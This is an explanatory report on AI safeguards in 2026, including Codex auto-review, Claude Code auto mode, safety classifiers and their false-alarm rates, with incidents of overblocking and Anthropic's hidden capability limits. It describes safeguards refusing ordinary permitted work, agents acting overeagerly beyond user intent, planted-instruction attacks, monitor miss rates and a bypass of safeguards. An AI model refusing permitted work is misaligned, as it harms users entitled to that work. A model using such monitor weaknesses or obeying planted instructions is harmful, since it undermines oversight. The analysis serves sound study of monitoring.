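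Opus 5 has its own safeguards, with narrower triggers for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is adding "account trust signals" to these safeguards to reduce false positives. The account's record may then affect the response, as it does for users OpenAI has flagged.

### Auto-review: a second agent checks the first

An AI agent may take thousands of actions in one session. Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain files and run local commands but has no network access by default. The agent needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox.

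Asking the user each time is also risky, because some users switch the restrictions off and others approve commands without understanding them. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether to allow each action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have been interrupted 720 times. The proportions vary with the task and the settings.

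It isn't clear how many such denials prevent harm. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had also approved. In each denial in that sample, the reviewer disagreed with a user, and either could have been wrong.

Auto-review also misses some dangerous actions. In tests with artificial cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. It denied 99.3% of actions resulting from planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It doesn't check anything the agent does inside the sandbox.

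According to OpenAI's undated *Auto-review*, a denial comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent can continue by a materially safer route or ask the user. The user can approve the exact action that was denied for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

If the reviewer denies three actions in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the current turn, which is the agent's work on one user message. Codex handles timeouts separately. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

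### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar system called auto mode, which became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing the user's project, mostly go ahead without a check. A classifier reviews the rest in two stages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision.

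Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports the results for each stage. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about actions the first has flagged.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
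| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but reduced recall. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 real overeager actions.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with people in a study reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, apparently because they had become used to approving harmless ones. They were not working on their own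 code, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who were.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

In March, Claude Code ended the process if nobody was available to answer during an automated run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, which is undated but newer than the August announcement, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent now keeps working.

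The two limits on repeated blocks respond to different problems. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session would collect 20 mistaken blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. Codex's limit of ten denials in 50 reviews avoids this buildup because older denials drop out of the count. If mistakes were independent, the chance of mistakenly blocking any three harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. But the mistakes are often related. Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If the classifier doesn't know that a company owns a certain server, for example, it may block every attempt to use it. Three blocks in a row can therefore indicate either an agent that keeps trying something dangerous or a classifier that keeps making the same mistake.

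Auto mode can also block an action that no monitor has judged dangerous. On some connections, Anthropic's server checks actions. If the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. Ten responses in a row without a verdict can end the turn.

### One alarm, seven possible causes

Anthropic's March article lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, misunderstand the consequences, follow planted instructions or pursue a goal of its own, although Anthropic had not seen the last in practice. Blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. Similarly, a TCP sender can resend a missing packet without knowing why it disappeared. The cause matters for later decisions, such as whether the user should lose access or get a weaker model.

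The table shows an invented case in which a safeguard has blocked an agent's attempt to upload a file of access keys to an outside website.

| Cause | What happened | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user is stealing the keys from a company. | Keep the block, review the account and suspend it if the review confirms the theft. |
| Legitimate dual-use work | The company has hired the user to test whether its keys can leak. | Confirm the company's permission, then allow the test. |
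| Classifier error | The keys are dummy values from a public tutorial. | Allow the upload, correct the classifier and clear the alarm from the user's record. |
| Software fault | The check timed out, and the system blocked the upload by default. | Run the check again without counting the block against the user. |
| Stolen account | An intruder is using a customer's account. | Lock the intruder out, alert the owner and restore access once the account is secure. |
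| Planted instructions | A web page that the agent read contained a hidden instruction to upload the keys. | Keep the block, make the agent disregard the page and warn the user, who keeps full access. |
| Overeager agent | An upload to the company's own server failed, so the agent tried a public site. | Keep the block and have the agent find a safer route or ask the user. |

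## How much an alarm says about misuse

The chance that an alarm was caused by misuse rather than one of the other six causes depends on how well the monitor works and how common misuse is. Similarly, the chance that a packet was lost to congestion depends on how often queues overflow.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

The chance that an alarm is correct depends, by Bayes' rule, on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are harmful. The recall, r, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that raise one.

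chance that an alarm is correct = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Precision is the number of correct alarms divided by the total number of alarms. If harmful cases are rare, nearly all cases are harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are harmful cases.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the rule to software that watches computers for break-ins. Its example is a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, so about two thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But a detector that catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000 produces about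 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct, even though it handles 99.9% of harmless events properly.

Judging such a detector by its 99.9% commits the base-rate fallacy, because it overlooks how rare intrusions are. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on avoiding false alarms than on recognising intrusions. Several detectors with published results had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than the hypothetical site could accept. However, the site's numbers were assumptions, and Axelsson acknowledged that the definition of one event was also somewhat arbitrary.

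The same rule applies to recent studies of AI monitors, where the base rate of harmful cases is much higher. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that look for AI agents going beyond their instructions. The best one, a language model acting as judge, had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. Since 8.1% of the test cases were harmful, about 60% of its alarms were correct. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would make 0.17% of its alarms correct.

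*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before they happen, assumes a base rate of 8%. This is an estimate of how often users send malicious queries, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. The right base rate for a particular service could be far lower.

Recall divided by the false positive rate gives the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of harm, whatever the base rate. For the judge in *StepShield*, this factor is 17. A pattern-matching monitor in the same test had 86% recall but flagged 78% of harmless cases, so its factor was only 1.1. Of its alarms, 8.9% were correct, while 8.1% of random alarms would be correct.

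A monitor that catches more harmful cases can still give weaker evidence of misuse if it also flags more harmless ones. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to work with 82.8% of toxin sequences and 37.6% of harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. A refusal therefore multiplied the odds that a sequence was a toxin by 2.2 for Sonnet 5 and by 11.5 for Opus 4.8. These were refusals by the models, not alarms from separate classifiers, but the same calculation applies to alarms.

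### An invented example with three groups of users

Suppose an AI service has a million users, and each sends one request. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | Users | Chance that a request is flagged | Users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Security professionals | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 989,900 | 0.2% | 1,980 |

The service flags 5,070 users, of whom 90 are misusers, so the chance of misuse after one flag is about 1.8%. Professionals make up 59% of flagged users but 1% of all users. The average false positive rate across all harmless users is about 0.5%.

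The flag raises the chance of misuse by a factor of nearly 180, from one in 10,000 to about one in 56. That is strong evidence, but the chance remains low because misuse was so rare to begin with.

Better recall would barely raise the chance that an alarm is correct. If the monitor caught every misuser, that chance would rise from 1.8% to 2.0%. If there were ten times as many misusers, it would rise to about 15%. A provider can't directly observe how many misusers there are, because it learns about them mainly through the monitors whose alarms it is trying to interpret.

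### When one cause sets off many alarms

Suppose each user sends three requests and the service flags all three from one user. An analyst who knows only the average false positive rate might treat the flags as independent and cube 0.5%. By that calculation, about one harmless user in eight million would get three false alarms, and the chance of misuse would be 99.8%.

With the groups in the example, about 21% of users who get three flags in a row are misusers. Three flags in a row happen to 73 of the 100 misusers, 270 of the 10,000 professionals, and almost none of the other users. The calculation with the average rate is wrong because a user's first flag already suggests that the user is a professional, whose next harmless request has a 30% chance of being flagged, not 0.5%.

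The table compares the chance of misuse under three assumptions about how false alarms repeat.

| Flags in a row | Independent, at the average rate | Independent within each group | One trigger causes every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 77% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 71% | 1.8% |

In the last column, whatever caused the first flag stays in the conversation and always triggers the later ones, for misusers and harmless users alike, so the later flags add no evidence of misuse.

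Mike Loukides described a real case of this kind in the O'Reilly Radar newsletter. Loukides used Claude every day to summarise articles from technology news sites, and one day Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked the task. Asked about the error, Claude pointed to a description of the site Hacker News that contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Loukides removed the words, but the original session still returned the same error for every prompt, even a request to save the corrected file. The task worked in a new session. Claude said the safeguards evaluate the whole conversation, which fits both the new session's success and Anthropic's account of its checks on other models. A system that counted each error as a separate suspicious request would have recorded another alarm with every prompt, although a single phrase caused them all.

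Counting alarms can mislead even without a lasting trigger, because people who send more requests collect more flags. If every user in the example sent 20 requests and the service suspended anyone with at least three flags, it would suspend almost all 100 misusers, along with about 9,650 professionals and nine other users. Only about 1% of the suspended users would be misusers, a smaller share than after a single flag on a single request.

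An earlier alarm can also make later ones more likely. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company gives its monitors more context for users it assesses as high risk. This should catch abuse that is hard to recognise from one message. It may also produce more alarms on the harmless work of a professional whom OpenAI has wrongly assessed as high risk, and those alarms would be weak evidence that the assessment was right.

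Alarms from several monitors can also mislead, because two classifiers that learned from the same examples may both flag the same harmless phrase. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it trains the model's refusals separately from its biology classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should help, but safeguards trained separately can still make the same mistakes.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the scores of different Anthropic classifiers agreed on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Two classifiers that read the text agreed more with each other than a text classifier did with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. These results show that the probe catches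 some attacks the text classifiers miss. Because the test used attacks, it doesn't show whether the false alarms of the probe and the text classifiers are independent, which matters when treating two alarms as stronger grounds for suspicion than one.

TCP makes a similar repeated mistake on a persistently noisy link. The sender cuts its window after each loss, but if steady interference causes all the losses, the tenth is no better evidence of congestion than the first. During a fade, the sender doubles its wait every time a retransmission fails, although a single fade may have destroyed every copy. Like the link's noise, the professional's job is a lasting condition that keeps producing the same ambiguous signal.

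### What a 1.8% chance of misuse justifies

A provider doesn't have to believe that a user is probably a misuser before it blocks a request. It has to compare the two possible mistakes. If p is the chance of misuse, blocking pays when

p × harm prevented by a correct block > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong block

Among users flagged once in the example, there are about 55 harmless users for each misuser. Blocking them is therefore worthwhile if a correct block prevents more than about 55 times as much harm as a wrong block causes. If a wrong block delays a user by five minutes, a correct one has to prevent harm equivalent to more than about four and a half hours of a user's time. Many attacks on computer systems do far more damage than that.

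The case is even stronger for biological weapons. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. It accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic, while a wrongly blocked user would get an answer from a weaker model instead.

How reliable an alarm must be depends on the response it triggers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the example of an invented company that uses AI to draft replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior employee check a correct draft costs $0.42. A check is worth its cost whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.8%, so even a weak alarm is worth acting on. The best choice of monitor also depends on how common errors are. A single monitor was cheapest when 2% of drafts had errors, but when 20% did, it was cheaper to check every draft that either of two monitors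 flagged.

False alarms can also make people less likely to act on real ones. Axelsson expected staff who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that it had accepted slightly lower recall from its automated code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that interrupts them too often.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in ordinary computer security. When hackers are a small share of users, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for responding to signals without acting on all of them or ignoring them all.

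#### Why a suspension needs more evidence than a block

A suspension stops requests that the monitor would have allowed. These are attacks the monitor misses if the user is misusing the system, and nearly all ordinary work otherwise.

Suppose each flagged user in the example would send another 100 requests during a week's suspension, all harmful for misusers and all harmless for the rest. Blocking requests one at a time would already stop 90 of a misuser's 100 requests, so the suspension stops only ten more. It also stops the 70 requests that the monitor would have allowed from a professional, and almost all 100 from any other user. Across everyone flagged once, the suspension stops about 450 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. It is therefore justified only if answering a harmful request does about 450 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one, compared with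 55 times for a single block.

Three flags in a row would reduce that figure from 450 to about 26, if false alarms are independent within each group. If one phrase in the conversation caused all three flags, the figure would stay at 450. A provider therefore needs to know why the flags repeated before using the repetition to justify a suspension.

This calculation treats every harmful request as equally damaging. But some attackers need only one success, and someone who sends 100 harmful requests to a system whose monitor has 90% recall will almost certainly get at least one through. That is a good reason to suspend a persistent attacker, and for catastrophic misuse it could justify a suspension on weak evidence. The case is much weaker when the likely harm is modest and the account belongs to a company that relies on the service.

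The possible harm can justify blocking a request on a 1.8% chance of misuse, but it can't justify accusing the user, because it doesn't make misuse any more likely. If the provider accused everyone flagged once of trying to misuse the service, it would be wrong about 98% of them. If it accused only users flagged three times, it would still be wrong about 79% of them.

OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Depending on the circumstances, OpenAI may add monitoring, invite the user to apply for trusted access, restrict some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. The first two responses burden a harmless user much less than a suspension or ban, so they can be reasonable even when misuse is much less likely.

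### Published error rates from 2025 and 2026

Applying Bayes' rule to a real service requires its error rates, but the published figures come from very different tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false positives for the first version of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent stress test of Anthropic's agent monitor. The table lists these with the companies' other figures.

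| Monitor and source | False positive rate | Recall | Cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weapons classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* | 1.5% | not comparable | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test |
| The same classifiers | 26% | not comparable | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test |
| Later weapons classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues | at most about 0.05% | not comparable | A month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
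| GPT-5.6 biology monitor, OpenAI | not given | 94.8% | Deliberately difficult cases |
| GPT-5.6 cybersecurity monitor, OpenAI | not given | 80.6% | Deliberately difficult cases |
| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic | 0.4% | 83% | 10,000 actions from employees' sessions for false positives, 52 real overeager actions for recall |
| Claude Code auto mode, Anthropic | not given | 93% | Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the monitor |
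| Claude Code auto mode, BestHub | 19.8% | 19.0% | 253 actions in scenarios based on four system administration tasks |

#### Ordinary users and specialists

The first weapons classifiers flagged graduate-level chemistry questions about 17 times as often as general ones. Larger classifiers did better at the same level of protection, so some of this gap came from the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry.

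*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar gap in Vals AI's tests of Claude Fable 5. Counting the model's refusals as failures barely changed its overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56%, so the model must have refused at least 37% of those questions. A low average across all traffic can hide a very high rate for specialists, as the 0.5% average in the invented example hides the professionals' 30%.

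Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly. The earlier system's flag rate was 0.38%. The false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, but the flag rate doesn't show how many flags were correct. Anthropic reported that an August 2026 update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85%. That is a large improvement for users, but it doesn't show what share of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes.

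#### Which harmful cases the test contains

Recall depends just as much on the test cases. OpenAI chose borderline conversations and cases from its own investigations, so its monitors may catch a larger share of more obvious misuse. Real attackers could also adapt to the monitor and evade it more often than the test cases did.

The three results for auto mode differ too much for any one of them to represent the system in general. BestHub's figures are the most troubling, because the monitor stopped harmful and harmless actions about equally often, so a block in that test was no evidence that an action was dangerous. Leaving out the 93 actions that never reached the classifier gives much the same result, with 29.7% recall and a 31.9% false positive rate. The scenarios varied in how precisely the user had specified the task, and Anthropic found in its own tests that the classifier often misjudges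 what a user has permitted. However, BestHub's test was small, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking. The test is good evidence of a weakness on ambiguous instructions, but not of how the system performs in everyday use.

A report must also define what counts as an alarm. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence against planted instructions that allowed some messages, denied others and referred many to a human reviewer. Under one convention for turning those outcomes into alarms, the defence had a false positive rate of 11.70% and a recall of 94.77%. Under another, the rates were 1.51% and 0.80%. Neither pair of figures shows the reviewers' workload, which was 68.5% of all traffic.

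#### Requests, sessions and users

A rate per request can't be compared with a rate per person, even if both are accurate. Suppose a monitor flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and each user sends 100. The share of harmless users flagged at least once could range from 0.5%, if every request from the same few users is flagged, to 50%, if no user is flagged twice. With the groups in the invented example, the share would be about 19%.

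*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this effect in detectors of AI-written text. The researchers ran the detectors on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed, so nearly every detection was a false alarm. The false positive rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant submitted several essays.

For agents, the rate may be per action or per session. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial by auto mode. A false positive rate of 0.4% per action would produce that figure with 26 actions per session, if every denial were a mistake and mistakes were independent. Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, and others probably came in clusters, so we can't use either figure to check the other without more detail. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*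 reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 falls back in under 5% of sessions. Comparing that figure with a rate per request would require the same detail.

The denial rate also depends on which actions are counted. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, auto-review denied 0.97% of the actions it reviewed but only 0.07% of all the agent's actions, because most actions needed no review.

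## Documented cases of AI safeguards acting on false alarms

Most of the error rates above come from tests, but in several incidents in 2026, safeguards stopped people's harmless requests in actual use. Some were mistakes about cause, in which a safeguard stopped work that the provider meant to allow. Others were deliberate overblocking, in which the provider chose a rule knowing that it would also stop harmless requests. Although the user may get the same message either way, a software fix or a better classifier can correct only a mistake about cause. Deliberate overblocking lasts until the provider changes its policy.

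### Codex, February 2026: the wrong model answers

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February with the fallback to GPT-5.2 already in place. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

A week later, a user found GPT-5.2 in the logs and complained in the Hacker News thread *Ask HN* (2026). The log entry from the evening of 12 February is good evidence of which model answered, but it doesn't record why. Slowness alone would have been much weaker evidence of a fallback. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day and wondered whether heavy load was the reason.

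Another user wrote that a bug at OpenAI had mistakenly flagged some people for cyber abuse, and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. If so, a software fault caused the alarms, not anything these people had asked. But this explanation comes from users, who didn't say how many accounts were affected. OpenAI wrote that it wanted very few users to need its verified access programme, but that doesn't show how many the checks had flagged.

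Flagged users were supposed to get the better model back by verifying their identity. At least one person in the Hacker News thread did, but the fallback later returned. Either the fault was still there, or a verified account could still trigger the checks.

Reports of false alarms continued after February. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, cites four from Codex's GitHub page, one from February and three from April. The April reports concern routine changes to a user interface, an entry for a machine learning competition, and work on a video downloader that used the developer's own browser cookies. Vaughan suggests that code handling cookies can resemble data theft, which might explain the last report. The other two April reports do not obviously resemble an attack.

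OpenAI's collaborators on the project replied to the user-interface report that it would help them tune the classifier. They apparently accepted that the alarm was a mistake, but didn't explain what caused it. Vaughan, an independent developer, writes of dozens of such reports, but the four cited are the affected users' own descriptions of their work. By April, Codex displayed a notice when it switched models, so users no longer had to search the logs to find out.

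### Opus 4.7, April 2026: ordinary edits blocked

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April but held back its stronger Mythos model over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Complaints about blocked requests followed that month, many from users of Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to models from several companies.

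The most detailed account is *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, on Cursor's forum. Opus 4.7 found more than 160 files saved in the wrong text format and labelled them critical to fix. Soon after it began correcting them, Anthropic's safeguards blocked it for violating the usage policy. The user couldn't see why, and nothing in the description suggests an attack.

In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), another user reported blocks on requests to change a setting from true to false and to write "Hello, world!", the traditional first exercise in programming. Such harmless requests are unlikely to have caused the alarm by themselves. The trigger may have been in the project files or instructions that a coding tool usually sends along with the user's request. The user also found that the error became more frequent when they repeated the same prompt, which would fit a conversation that still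 contained the trigger. The report lists the model as both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so it is unclear which one was in use.

A reply on Cursor's behalf in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy* is stronger evidence, because Cursor handles requests from many customers and could recognise a pattern that a single user couldn't. The reply confirmed that the errors came from Anthropic, said Opus 4.7's filters were noticeably stricter than those of Opus 4.6, and reported many false positives on legitimate code from other users too, although it included no figures. Anthropic later said that Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests, so people who moved to 4.7 were probably meeting such blocks for the first time.

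SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises reporting by The Register, counts over 30 complaints on Claude Code's GitHub page in April. Their causes were probably not all the same:

- Some users reported that Claude refused prompts in Russian. If the language was the trigger, this was a classifier error.
- Others had teaching material for cybersecurity courses blocked. This is dual-use work, and a classifier may have recognised its subject correctly without being able to tell that it came from a course.
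- Some customers already had Anthropic's approval for cybersecurity work, but the safeguards failed to recognise it when they used the API. That points to a fault in how the approval reached the safeguards, which a better classifier wouldn't repair.

Calculating an error rate from the thirty complaints would require knowing how many requests the model handled. Complaints had been rising since October 2025, and growth in Claude Code's use could account for some of the increase.

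Cursor suggested switching to another model, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This let people keep working but did not address the cause.

Other complaints from the same weeks had nothing to do with safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes a month of reports that Claude's answers had become worse to three product changes. The company had changed how much reasoning Claude Code did by default, introduced a storage optimisation that discarded earlier reasoning, and altered the model's instructions to make answers shorter. It had resolved all three by 20 April. A user whose assistant seemed less capable that month could easily have wrongly blamed a hidden safeguard, so an explicit policy error is much better evidence of a safeguard than a drop in quality.

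### Fable 5, June 2026: a rule that expects false alarms

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it told users that the safeguards would stop harmless requests. Anthropic described them as "still stricter than would be ideal" and estimated that they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and users got a notice each time.

At launch, Anthropic's rule for biology and chemistry sent most requests on these subjects to Opus 4.8. A classifier that flagged a student's biology homework was therefore working as intended, because the rule applied to the subject regardless of who asked. The flag was a false alarm if the classifier was supposed to detect misuse, but retraining it to recognise biology more accurately wouldn't have helped the student.

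Anthropic said it made the rule this broad because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapies. The test used unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's newest models outperformed specialised protein models, despite having no training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with overly broad safeguards instead of waiting for more precise ones. An August update narrowed the biology rule.

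The 5% average greatly understates the effect on specialists. Vals AI, a company that tests models, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found some of the biology blocks comically broad but defended the launch, arguing that Anthropic wouldn't have released the model without the safeguards. By this reasoning, users who fall back to Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions are still better off, because otherwise they would have used it all the time.

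This argument is persuasive for users of Anthropic's apps, where the weaker model answers automatically, but less so for API developers, who got no answer unless they had set up a fallback. It also depends on the only alternative to these safeguards being no release, when Anthropic could have released the model later with better safeguards.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 also had a restriction, invisible to users, on requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing the chips they run on. According to the original system card, which thezvi quotes, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful. Its methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and making small adjustments to its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic,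 concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic restricted this work and hid the restriction for different reasons. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a concern about helping other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the developers most willing to break them.

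*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explains why it hid the limits. When users can see a safeguard act, they can reword a request until it gets through. The provider then has to block a wider range of requests to keep the safeguard effective. A hidden safeguard gives users no feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and expected very few false positives.

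Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections from several prominent figures. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

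Howard's objection would apply just as much to a visible restriction. The secrecy created another problem, because a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened it.

Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and every deliberately limited answer is also poor. About 0.6% of all poor answers would then be deliberate. But if all the limited requests came from 0.1% of organisations, which sent 0.1% of traffic, Anthropic would have limited 30% of those organisations' requests, and about 90% of their poor answers would be deliberate. An organisation that didn't know which group it was in could not tell how much to trust a poor answer.

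thezvi made a related argument. If 3% of queries come with a worry about sabotage, that does more damage than openly switching models in 0.3% of cases, ten times as many as Anthropic's hidden limits affected.

Anthropic reversed the policy on 10 June, the day after launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that the change would produce more false positives, since it now had to make the safeguard harder to probe, but users could at least recognise and report them. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

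The policy is well documented because Anthropic published it and then apologised for it. There is far less evidence about its effects. Users couldn't reliably identify a weakened answer, so neither their silence nor their suspicions reliably show how often mistakes occurred. Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. It tracked these as a possible concern for the model's welfare and found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

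### A new classifier after the Amazon report

On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' bypass, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. People made these decisions, not an automatic safeguard, but the effect resembled OpenAI's suspension of a whole organisation over one unidentified user.

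Anthropic disputed how much the bypass had revealed. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. The company concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

Anthropic still worked with the government on the new classifier, which by the company's own account blocked something of little danger and caused more false alarms for ordinary programmers. The classifier's main benefit may have been to get Fable 5 back into use, since the government lifted the controls on the day Anthropic announced the classifier. Anthropic also had a general reason to close the gap, because the safety margin helps protect against more serious jailbreaks.

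This case combines deliberate overblocking with mistakes about cause. Anthropic meant to block the Amazon technique even when the work was harmless. It didn't mean to block ordinary debugging, but it knew the classifier would sometimes mistake it for the technique and accepted those errors. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the problem, so its admission is good evidence that false alarms increased. It gave no rate, so the size of the increase is unknown.

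Anthropic later reduced the interruptions, and in *Claude Fable 5.2* it invites teams whose legitimate work is still affected to apply for adjusted safeguards.

Complaints have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports that users found Claude Opus 5.5 blocking reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions by studying its finished form.

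### When a blocked question counts as a wrong answer

A block can also mislead people who are measuring what a model can do. If a safeguard blocks a benchmark question, the testing software may receive no answer and mark the question wrong, which lowers the score even if the model could have answered correctly.

Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56%, a difference of about 75 of the 198 questions, when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Its rank fell from second to 94th. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, answered 94.1% correctly in Anthropic's own test. The lower score is useful to a developer whose program would receive those refusals, but it is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge.

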